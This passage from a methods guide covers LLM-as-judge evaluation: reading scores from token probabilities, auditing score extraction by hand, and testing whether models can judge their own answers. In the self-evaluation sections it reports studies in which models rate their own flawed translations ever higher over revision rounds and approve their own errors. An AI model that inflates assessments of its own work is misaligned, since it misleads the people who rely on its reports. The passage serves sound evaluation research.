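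A ten-point scale has the same problem if the model splits 10 into a 1 and a 0, because the best score then starts with the same token as the worst. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, where the scale ran up to 10, expected scores lowered Qwen3 14B's average accuracy on paired answers from 74% to 64%, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with those of GPT-5-Mini. The paper attributes this result to poorly calibrated probabilities, but the token split may explain it, since Qwen3 models do split 10 into two tokens. A scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9 avoids the problem.

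### When the first token isn't the verdict

Some judges start explaining even when the prompt asks for a single character. A program that compares only the probabilities of the permitted answers still returns a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders. Three Qwen3 judges failed to start with a verdict in at least one order on 12% to 49% of the pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark.

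On 924 such pairs, the verdict from the first-token probabilities changed with the order of the answers 89.7% of the time, nearly always because the program picked whichever answer came first. When the judges could finish writing, their verdicts changed 47.5% of the time. The two methods differed in overall accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten test conditions, because the judges were close to guessing with both. The error therefore matters most to someone measuring a judge's sensitivity to order.

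A reply that opens with one verdict can still end with the other. This happened in up to 5.5% of such replies, depending on the judge. Villuri and colleagues suggest using the first token when it is a verdict and letting the judge write a full reply otherwise. In their tests, this avoided 85.5% of the text generation.

### When the model answers a different question

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe version of this problem. In the experiment, one model reads a passage and writes a short note about it. Another model sees the note and a multiple-choice question about the passage. It forecasts how many of 100 readers would answer correctly if they had seen only the note, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

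The prompt quotes the reader's question in full, including its closing instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and the request for a forecast follows. In the example that Guo and colleagues print, the note is about a Japanese woman's trip to the United States and states that the right answer is A. The scoring program compares the probabilities of the five forecasts at the first token of the reply. But Qwen3-4B gives the letter A a probability of almost exactly 1 there, and the five forecasts a combined probability of 5 × 10⁻¹².

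Renormalizing makes this tiny remainder look like a confident forecast. About 98% of it is on the digit 5, so the program reports a forecast of 50 with near certainty. When the model was free to continue, it wrote "A", its answer to the reader's question, and then its forecast, "50", on a new line. The program read the probabilities at the first position, where the model was answering the question.

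In 60 tests with notes about an unrelated passage, an answer letter was still the most probable token 58 times, so the model wasn't just copying the answer from the note. Deleting the quoted instruction to answer with a letter completely stopped answer letters from being the most probable token in three Qwen3 models, so that instruction was the cause.

### Option mass and the answer stem

Option mass is the share of next-token probability that falls on the permitted answers. Guo and colleagues calculate it by adding up the probabilities of the answers' first tokens, counting a token only once if several answers share it. This requires no human ratings. They treat a median below 0.5 as a warning, because in at least half the cases most of the probability falls on other tokens. With the original forecasting prompt, the median was below 0.5 for all nine models they tested.

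Guo and colleagues fixed this with an answer stem, which is text placed at the start of the model's reply for it to continue. With the stem "Out of 100 such readers, about ", the natural next token is a number, and the median option mass rose above 0.5 for all nine models. They then measured how well the forecasts separated a reader model's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The average for three Qwen3 models rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

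The repaired forecasts were still weak. Measured by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, they were slightly worse than always predicting 50%. With the stem, the program read the model's answer to the right question, but the model was still not good at answering it.

### A self-evaluation that read the wrong word

The same fault affected the P(True) measure in lm-polygraph, a published software library for estimating how uncertain a model is. P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being right. To compute it, the library shows the model a question and the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and reads the probability of the word "True" at the start of the reply.

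The models' most probable next token was usually something else. For three Qwen3 models, it was an answer letter from A to D on 387, 496 and 500 of 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, it was nearly always the start of "(A)" or "(B)". With reasoning mode on, which is the library's default for two of these models, in a test of 64 questions it was always the marker that opens the model's reasoning.

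Guo and colleagues tested two repairs. One keeps the position but divides the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False". The other adds the stem "The possible answer is (" and compares the probabilities of "A" and "B". The table shows how well each version separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones, averaged over the three Qwen3 models. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Reading | MMLU | TriviaQA |
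|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" (library default) | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" as a share of "True" and "False" | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| A as a share of A and B, after the stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

The default score depends on how much probability the model gives "True" and "False" together and how it divides that probability between them. In Qwen3-4B, the total tended to be smaller when the answer was right, so the default score ranked right answers below wrong ones. Dividing by the total removes this effect, even though the two words together had almost no probability.

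Low option mass therefore doesn't prove that a score is useless. Renormalizing the probabilities was enough to repair P(True), but the forecasting program had also renormalized, and its forecasts were no better than guessing. Only a comparison with known outcomes could distinguish the two cases. The stem also doesn't help every model. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, the default scored 0.659 and the version with the stem scored 0.597, although this difference could be due to chance.

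Quoted questions can also mislead an ordinary judge that writes its verdict for a script to read. In a default grading prompt from the evaluation framework OpenCompass, A means the answer is correct and B means it is incorrect, but the prompt also quotes a multiple-choice question and the letter of its right option. Guo and colleagues ran 500 cases in two versions that differed only in the order of the options. Llama-3-8B gave 44 wrong verdicts when the quoted letter matched the letter of the wrong verdict, and 1 when the quoted letter was C or D.

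### G-Eval's missing space

G-Eval's prompt for rating summaries ends with the name of the quality and a colon, as in "Coherence:", with no space after it. A model would normally write a space or a line break next, so the digits get little probability at that position. When Guo and colleagues ran the prompt on Qwen3-4B, the digits 1 to 5 had a combined probability of about 0.00001. They also tried all four qualities on seven open models, and a digit was not the most probable token in any of the 44,800 ratings.

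Adding a space to each option, so that the program looks for " 1" instead of "1", gives every summary the same score if the program reads only the first token. All seven models treat the space and the digit as separate tokens, so all five options begin with the same token and get the same probability. Option mass still rises to 0.99 on Qwen3-4B, which can make the change look like a fix.

The program can avoid both problems by supplying the space and then scoring each option in full. This raised agreement with human ratings in 19 of 28 combinations of model and quality, by up to 0.22 in rank correlation, and lowered it in the other 9, by up to 0.08. So the original reading often preserved some information about quality, even though it used only a tiny share of the probability.

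### Six checks before using the probabilities

Guo and colleagues recommend six checks for any score calculated this way:

1. Measure the option mass at the exact position the program reads, using the full prompt. A median below 0.5 is a warning.
2. Find the most probable token among all tokens, not only the permitted answers. If it is a letter when the prompt asks for a number, the model may be answering a quoted question.
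3. Let the model continue freely from that position and read what it writes.
4. Check that the permitted answers begin with different tokens when they follow the actual prompt.
5. Look at the last characters of the prompt as the model receives it, and test whether a space is missing.
6. Try an answer stem, repeat the other checks, and compare the new scores with whatever they are meant to predict.

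For a judge, the last step is usually to compare its scores with human ratings. The first five steps need only a few dozen prompts and can reveal a fault before anyone pays for those ratings.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

These methods work only if the evaluator can see the token probabilities. People who run an open model themselves can see all the probabilities, but companies that sell access to a model may show only some or none. Villuri and colleagues tested only open models because, they write, the interfaces to frontier judges don't expose the necessary numbers.

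Access to only the most probable tokens may be enough for a short scale. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, so the study assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score missing from the list. On a five-point scale, this hardly affects the expected score if the listed scores hold most of the probability. A list of 20 tokens can't cover a 100-point scale, but it still shows the most probable token, and adding up the probabilities of the listed scores gives a minimum for the total probability of all valid scores.

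If token probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can run the judge several times and average the written scores, as Chiang and Lee did with 20 replies per item. At a temperature of 1, this average approaches the expected score as the number of runs grows. A temperature of 0.7 would move the long-run average toward the most likely score, from 3.68 to 3.75 for the first answer in the example at the start of this section.

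The drawback is that this takes many runs. The standard deviation of the first answer's scores is 0.95, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.95 / √10 = 0.30. The second answer's expected score is 0.6 points higher, and it takes about 16 runs per answer to make that gap twice its standard error. The evaluator also has to extract a score from each run's written verdict.

Each repeated run can follow a different line of reasoning, so the average score reflects disagreement between explanations, which a single run would miss, as well as the uncertainty that remains after each explanation. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can combine the two methods by generating a few explanations, computing the expected score after each one, and averaging the results.

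Comparing whole systems takes fewer runs per answer, because random errors partly cancel out across answers. If the judge scores 200 answers once each, and all are as uncertain as the first one, its randomness gives the system's average score a standard error of only 0.07. Extra runs are most useful when each score matters, for example when a program uses the scores to pick the best of several answers.

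## Reading scores by hand and auditing the extraction

A person can also read each verdict and type the score into a spreadsheet. People interpret oddly worded verdicts better than scripts do, but they make typing errors, get tired and may favor a system they recognize. In a large evaluation, reading by hand is most useful as a check on a script.

### What a person reads better

The five-step cascade of patterns described earlier read only two of eight awkward verdicts correctly. A careful person would read all eight correctly, including the one that revises its score, the one that gives its score in words and the one that stops before giving a score.

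A person can also tell a refusal from a formatting problem, and can recognize a verdict that doesn't settle on one score. If the verdict is "somewhere between a 3 and a 4", a script that takes the last number returns 4. A person would notice the ambiguity, but would still need a rule for what to record.

### How often people make mistakes

No published study seems to measure how accurately people copy scores out of judges' verdicts. The closest measurements come from medicine and psychology, and they are only analogies.

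*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. In single entry, one person types values from a structured form into a database. In double entry, two people do this independently and a third resolves the differences. In record abstraction, someone searches a patient's medical record for the values. The last column shows how many errors the pooled rates would produce in 2,000 scores.

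| Method | Pooled error rate | Range across studies | Errors in 2,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | 6.57% | 0.70% to 27.84% | 131 |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.04% to 6.50% | 6 |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.04% to 0.33% | 3 |

Copying a 4 from a line that reads "Score: 4" is much like single entry. Finding the score in a rambling verdict is more like record abstraction, although a verdict is far shorter than a medical record and the reader needs only one number from it. The error rate for reading verdicts is probably between the rates for single entry and record abstraction.

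These rates are rough. Few of the studies were controlled comparisons, and Garza and colleagues note that different ways of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more. Error rates also vary widely between teams. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (2018) reports first-entry error rates from about 0.02% to 2.12% of values across four sites. To know how accurate a particular pair of readers is, an evaluator has to measure it.

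Checking entries by eye is a poor way to catch mistakes. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to single entry, double entry, or single entry followed by a check by eye. The students who checked by eye made about 30 times as many errors as those who entered everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who never checked. Two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a questionnaire's items measure the same thing.

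### Readers who know which system they are scoring

A reader who knows which system wrote an answer may unintentionally settle doubtful verdicts in that system's favor. Medical researchers have measured a similar effect in trials where two sets of assessors judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed, and only one set knew which treatment each patient had received.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials. Assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received exaggerated its benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the exaggeration. A small share of decisions can therefore matter if they are all biased in the same direction.

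Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled comparisons within 83 trials and found an exaggeration of about 14%. In *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings* (2020), people scored duplicate video clips labelled with either true or false times that the fish had spent out of water, and their expectations did not bias the scores.

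The risk for someone reading verdicts depends on how much they have to judge for themselves, which is almost nothing for "Score: 3" and a lot for "a 3, maybe a 4." In the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues combined, the exaggeration was 45% for the most subjective outcomes and 7% for moderately subjective ones, though the link with subjectivity was not statistically significant.

Expectations can also affect which mistakes people notice. The blog post *more bad news the misreporting of statistical results in psychology journals* (2011) quotes work by Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts, who found that around 18% of statistical results in psychology papers were misreported. The errors often agreed with what the researchers expected, possibly because people recheck surprising numbers but accept welcome ones.

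A reader's rules can also change over time. Someone who records "between a 3 and a 4" as 3 in the morning may record it as 4 in the afternoon. If the spreadsheet groups the verdicts by system, the change affects some systems and not others. Nobody can rerun a person's choices, so a reader who changes a rule has to go back through the verdicts.

### Scattered slips and repeated mistakes

Apart from favoritism and drift, the errors people make when reading scores by hand are mostly random. A tired reader might type 3 instead of 4 for one verdict and 5 instead of 4 for another. A script makes the same mistake every time it processes the same format, and some systems or judges use that format far more than others.

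Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 scores are wrong by two points. If the errors go up or down at random, they typically shift the average by about 0.014. If a script makes all 50 too low, the average falls by 0.10. With 10,000 scores and the same error rate, the random shift shrinks to less than 0.005, but the script still lowers the average by 0.10.

Scattered errors often don't change a study's conclusions. In four drug trials described in *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* (2020), double entry reduced the number of errors but had little effect on the estimates of how well the drug worked. However, Garza and colleagues point out that data errors weaken correlations, so careless reading of scores can make a judge seem to agree less with human raters than it does.

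The marking experiment in *EuroLLM-22B* shows how a script can change a comparison. The script and a person marked the same replies, and the models' accuracies on two of the harder benchmarks were as follows:

| Model | GPQA, script | GPQA, person | MMLU-Pro, script | MMLU-Pro, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 50% | 56% | 66% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 54% | 62% | 59% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46% | 46% | 59% | 59% |

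When the script scored the answers, Gemma beat Llama on both benchmarks and tied with Qwen on MMLU-Pro, but it came last on both when the person scored them. Gemma followed the requested format more closely than the other models, so the script didn't lower its score. The person's marks were the standard, so the experiment can't measure how often the person was wrong.

Script failures can be even more concentrated in one model, which an audit that reports only an overall error rate can miss. When models had to measure angles and distances in medical images, MedVision's strict script rejected 26.2% of all replies and 90.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's replies.

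### Write the reading rules first

An audit compares a script's scores with those of people who read the same verdicts. The readers need written rules before they start, because otherwise they will make up rules as they meet difficult cases, perhaps after seeing which choice helps which system. For a scale from 1 to 5, the rules might look like this:

| What the judge wrote | What the reader records |
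|---|---|
| A score, then a revised score | The last score the judge settles on |
| "Four out of five" | 4 |
| "3.5" | 3.5, even if the prompt asked for whole numbers |
| "Between a 3 and a 4" | RANGE, with both numbers |
| "4/10" | WRONG SCALE, with the original text |
| "I can't rate this answer" | REFUSAL |
| A reply that stops before the score | CUT OFF |
| Praise or criticism without a score | NONE |

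The last rule stops readers from guessing a score from the judge's tone, which would mean judging the output themselves. The codes also let the analyst wait until averaging to choose one way to treat all ranges, and change that choice without anyone rereading the verdicts.

Published rules for extracting answers can serve as examples. *StemBind* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, accepts a single tagged answer, uses a fallback rule for a single untagged one, and marks a reply invalid if it contains several answers or none. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, tells its judge not to credit an answer that a model mentions while reasoning but never settles on.

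Two people should try the rules on 20 or 30 verdicts that won't be in the audit, compare their results and fix any unclear rules. After that, the rules should stay the same.

### Draw a sample weighted toward trouble

Most verdicts in a typical run follow the format, so a small random sample may contain hardly any unusual ones. It is better to divide the verdicts by how the script handled them and sample the doubtful groups more heavily. Suppose a run has 10,000 verdicts:

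| Group | Verdicts | Read by people | Wrong scores found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pattern matched | 9,300 | 300 | 0 |
| A looser backup pattern matched | 500 | 100 | 12 |
| Script found no score | 200 | 200 | Not applicable |

The readers found 12 wrong scores among the 400 extracted scores they checked, or 3%. This overstates the error rate for the whole run, because verdicts from the backup pattern make up a much larger share of the sample than of the run. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 0 + 500 × 0.12 = 60 wrong scores among 9,800, or 0.6%. The 200 failures need no scaling, since people read them all and can fill in any scores the script missed.

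In *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026), six people checked a judge on 39 items, 21 of them contested and 12 with low confidence. The judge matched the human majority on 26 of the 33 items that had one (79%). The sample was deliberately difficult, so the judge might do better on ordinary items.

The sample should also include enough verdicts from every system and every judge, because the audit could otherwise miss a format that appears in only one system's verdicts.

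### Read blind, then compare

Readers should see the verdicts in random order, along with the scale and the rules, but not the name of the system or the script's score. Asking people to confirm a number already on the screen amounts to the visual checking that did so badly in Barchard and Pace's experiment. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which tests simulated witnesses in legal cases, the human annotators got the same definitions as the judge but not its scores.

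Hiding a system's name isn't always enough, since the verdict can quote the answer or mention the system. A script can replace known names with a neutral label. At least one reader should have no stake in the result.

Two people should independently read every verdict in the sample. To check for drift, the organizer can repeat 20 early verdicts near the end and see whether each reader records the same scores. When the two readers differ, they reread the verdict and the rules, and if they still disagree, a third person decides. The organizer keeps both original readings and the final one.

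Two readers can agree on a score and both be wrong, because an ambiguous verdict can mislead them in the same way. If their slips were independent and each slipped on 1% of verdicts, both would slip on the same verdict only about once in 10,000.

The analyst then compares the final readings with the script's scores and sorts the differences by cause and by system. If the script turned "3.5" into 3 in the sample, for example, the analyst can search all the verdicts for decimals to find others with the same problem. After correcting the script, the analyst should test it on a new sample, because the correction was designed to fix the errors in the old one.

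### How many verdicts to read

If a script gets a share *p* of verdicts wrong, the probability of finding no errors in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and a sample of 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so finding no errors in 300 verdicts puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For any large sample with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 / *n*.

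Finding an error or two raises the limit:

| Verdicts read | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The limit applies only to the verdicts from which the sample was drawn. In the example above, finding no errors in 300 verdicts means the strict pattern probably gets fewer than 1% of its 9,300 verdicts wrong, which could still be up to 93 scores. The limit doesn't cover verdicts read by the backup pattern.

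The limit applies to all the systems together, not to each one separately. If the 300 verdicts came from ten systems, with 30 from each, the limit for any one system is about 9.5%. An evaluator who suspects a problem with one system should read 300 of that system's verdicts.

The limit also shows whether extraction errors could change a ranking. On a scale from 1 to 5, a wrong score is off by at most four points, provided the script accepts only valid scores. If fewer than 1% of each system's scores are wrong, each average is off by less than 0.04 and the gap between two systems by less than 0.08. Extraction errors therefore couldn't reverse a lead of 0.2, but they might reverse a lead of 0.05.

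### When to read everything

At 20 seconds per verdict, one person can read 500 verdicts in under three hours but would need about 56 hours for 10,000. Two people can reasonably read every verdict in a set of a few hundred, since writing and auditing a script would take about as long. A simple script can still provide a third reading to catch typing errors.

When there are thousands of verdicts, a script should extract the scores, and people should read the audit sample and every verdict in which the script found no score. If there are too many failures to read, the script or the judge's prompt should be improved first. People should repeat the audit whenever the judge, prompt or language changes, because any of these changes can introduce formats that the script wasn't written to handle.

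When two systems have very close scores and the choice between them matters, it is also worth reading every verdict for both. Reading only the verdicts of the system that did worse than expected would bias the comparison, because most corrections would be in that system's favor.

### What to publish

Other people can check an extraction only if they have the raw verdicts. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* rechecked all 486,620 of its judge's replies and found that fewer than 0.01% needed the more tolerant backup method. Promising to share data on request is a weak substitute. Bakker and Wicherts requested data from researchers whose papers contained errors, and 24% supplied it.

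Along with the verdicts, evaluators should publish the exact script, the reading rules and a list of every score that a person changed. They should give the number of failures for each system, separated into refusals, cut-off replies and other causes, and state how they treated them. For the audit, they should report the error rate, its uncertainty and the method used to measure it, as Garza and colleagues advise for clinical data. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, for example, reports wrong extractions in 0.9% of 500 replies. If we treat those replies as a simple random sample, that figure is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2%.

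## Testing whether a model can tell that its own answer is wrong

After an audit shows that the extracted scores match what the judge wrote, the evaluator can test whether the judge was right. For self-evaluation, the simplest test uses questions with known answers. The model answers each question, then states whether its answer is right or how likely it is to be right. A script compares these statements with the answer key.

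The share of correct verdicts can mislead. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and approves everything it writes gives the right verdict 90% of the time without catching any errors. The evaluator should therefore report both how many wrong answers the model approved and how many right answers it rejected.

### Calibration and ranking

If the model gives probabilities, the evaluator can check its calibration and its ranking ability. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. It ranks well if it gives right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie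 counting as half (*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, 2026). Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for ten of its answers:

| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The model is overconfident at every level. Its stated probabilities average 78%, but only 60% of its answers are right. To find the AUROC, we pair each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher probability in 13 pairs and ties in 7. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (13 + 3.5) / 24 = 0.69.

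Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. If it gave every answer 60% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this kind of case to show why calibration isn't enough. If the model instead gave 99% to the right answers and 98% to the wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1, but it would be badly overconfident. Developers need good ranking if they want to send the most doubtful answers to a person, and good calibration if they show the probabilities to users.

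The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model that always gives 60% scores 0.240, slightly better than the 0.244 of the model in the table, even though a constant probability can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Asking for the probability that an answer is true

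Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early version of this test at Anthropic. Their models, with up to 52 billion parameters, answered trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming questions. The researchers measured P(True), the probability each model assigned to its own answer being correct.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration but did much less to help P(True) rank right answers above wrong ones. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and this difference grew with model size. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

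Models of every size judged smaller models' answers more easily than their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest this is because a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between true and false, or because the model is overconfident about them.

Most of these models were trained only to continue text. Newer studies often ask chat models to state their confidence as a number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the stated confidence averaged 88% and varied too little with question difficulty. It matched correctness more closely in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models also gave finer estimates, only 61.1% of which were multiples of five, compared with 91.4% for the other chat models.

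*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models became better calibrated as they reasoned. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when their prompt contained three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning, so the benefit seems to come from the reasoning itself and not only from special training.

Small models do much worse. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.68, and the models gave the top confidence value for 87% to 97% of their answers. The extraction script failed to parse the replies for 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones, so dropping those replies made the models look less accurate than they were.

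A model's confidence can also be measured from its token probabilities instead of a number it states. After Guo and colleagues fixed the software error described earlier in how P(True) was read, P(True) ranked Qwen3 models' trivia answers better than any of the library's 14 default single-answer measures.

### Revising an answer without feedback

Another test is to have the model review its answer and try again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this without any outside information about whether the answer was right. For comparison, they also ran a version that used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

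| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, the model revises only wrong answers, so its accuracy can't fall, and on a multiple-choice test even a guess can raise it. Without the key, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. How much accuracy fell depended on the prompt, perhaps because asking a model to look for problems suggests that there are some. With one prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in a sample of 200.

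A review also has to improve accuracy enough to justify the extra computation. In a separate test on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of problems right with one answer and 82.5% with a majority vote over three answers, with no review.

Reasoning models often check their work before giving a first answer. This changes what the experiment measures, because a separate review has fewer errors left to find. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

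On tasks with detailed checklists, reasoning models still revise poorly without help. In *RefineBench* (2025), the best score after five rounds was below 32%, and most models stopped revising after three or four rounds although their answers were still inadequate. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), by contrast, four small models kept correcting wrong answers over several rounds and changed few right answers to wrong ones. Writing an explicit critique first helped in most settings. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore too sweeping today, but an evaluator still has to check whether each review step gives better results than leaving the answers unchanged.

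### Scores that rise while the text stays the same

When a model scores and revises its own text over many rounds, its scores can diverge from the text's real quality. In the paper *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models do translation, writing and mathematics tasks, then score and revise their own output up to ten times. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score.

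Translation scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 meaning no errors. A graduate student rated 50 examples from the start and the end of the process for three models translating from Yoruba. GPT-4 scored its own translations an average of 8.1 points too high at the start and 14.6 points too high after ten rounds. The average overestimate rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. None of the models had measurably improved its translations.

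In one example, the Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that no longer have diabetes. GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Both GPT-4 and the human rater gave this −11. Two revisions later, the text described "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human rater still gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0.

The rule for accepting revisions probably explains part of the increase. Even if a model's scores were noisy but not biased, keeping a revision whenever its score rose would favor versions that the model had overrated. Xu and colleagues found less bias in larger models and in models that received accurate external feedback.

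Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-round experiment with reasoning models. The early stopping in *RefineBench* is consistent with models overrating their own work, but that benchmark didn't track the gap between a model's scores and those of human raters.

### When checking is easier than solving

Self-evaluation can work because some answers, such as a completed Sudoku, are easier to check than to find. A model can also catch a slip by redoing the work differently. If it adds 47, 38 and 25 and gets 100, adding them in another order will probably give the correct total, 110, because it is unlikely to make the same slip again. But a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably approve "Sydney" when it checks its answer, because the same gap in its knowledge causes both the error and the approval.

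Lu and colleagues tested this difference with 37 models on nine sets of problems. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model gets 60% of questions right and 75% of the answers it accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for general knowledge and specialist science, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

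Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers. Stronger models were more likely to approve their own errors. The training that turned Qwen base models into reasoning models increased this tendency, though it also made them better at checking answers from other model families. Lu and colleagues also found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Another, simpler reason may be that if a reasoning model has already checked its work, the remaining errors are the ones it missed, and it may well miss them again.

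Some evidence is more positive. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check each step of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems and compared their verdicts with human labels. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Approving every step would only have made the two shares equal, so the models must have caught some of their errors.

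Models may also be able to detect their own factual errors. *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes the conclusion that models can never check facts better than they produce them, and compares checking a fact to recognizing a name that one couldn't recall.

Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of writing down two networks with different structures. This is easy, because any two networks with different numbers of links will do, but verifying that two arbitrary networks differ in structure can be very hard.

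### Whose answer it appears to be

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it doesn't look for errors in text that appears to be its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by inserting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

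Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training and compared how often they reached the right answer after a user's error and after their own. Their success rate averaged 64.5% lower after their own errors, a relative drop about as large as going from 80% to 28%. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error removed most of the difference. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, because the usual examples for chat models contain almost no self-corrections, while those for reasoning models contain many.

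However, the models hadn't made these errors themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong intermediate claim from a model's reasoning and repeated it in a user's message, a tool's output or a memory block entry. For each test, they selected 30 problems on which the model had failed to correct the claim without being asked to check, then asked it to check its reasoning. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it in 60% of cases when a user's message repeated it and in 87% when the memory block did. In a test on another model, repeating the claim within the model's own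 reasoning barely helped, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect.

The final answers hardly became more accurate, because the models had often reached the right result without mentioning the wrong claim. Chen and colleagues measured whether a model points out an error, which matters to someone reading its critique but is different from getting the answer right. Reasoning models gained less from the new labels, partly because they already rejected more of the claims, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected all of them under every label.

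Telling a model who wrote a text has had mixed effects. When models rated code, naming the model itself or another model as the author made little difference, as described earlier. But in *Who Flips?* (2026), all seven models changed their answers more often when told that they had written a counterargument than when it was anonymous. The average difference was 7.1 percentage points.

The position of the answer in the conversation matters more for ratings of code. Khullar and colleagues found that AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, a smaller drop than the one described earlier for patches rated in the same reply. More hidden reasoning didn't consistently reduce the drop. A test should therefore use errors the model really made and place them where they will appear in the conversation in actual use.

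### Corrections that a program can verify

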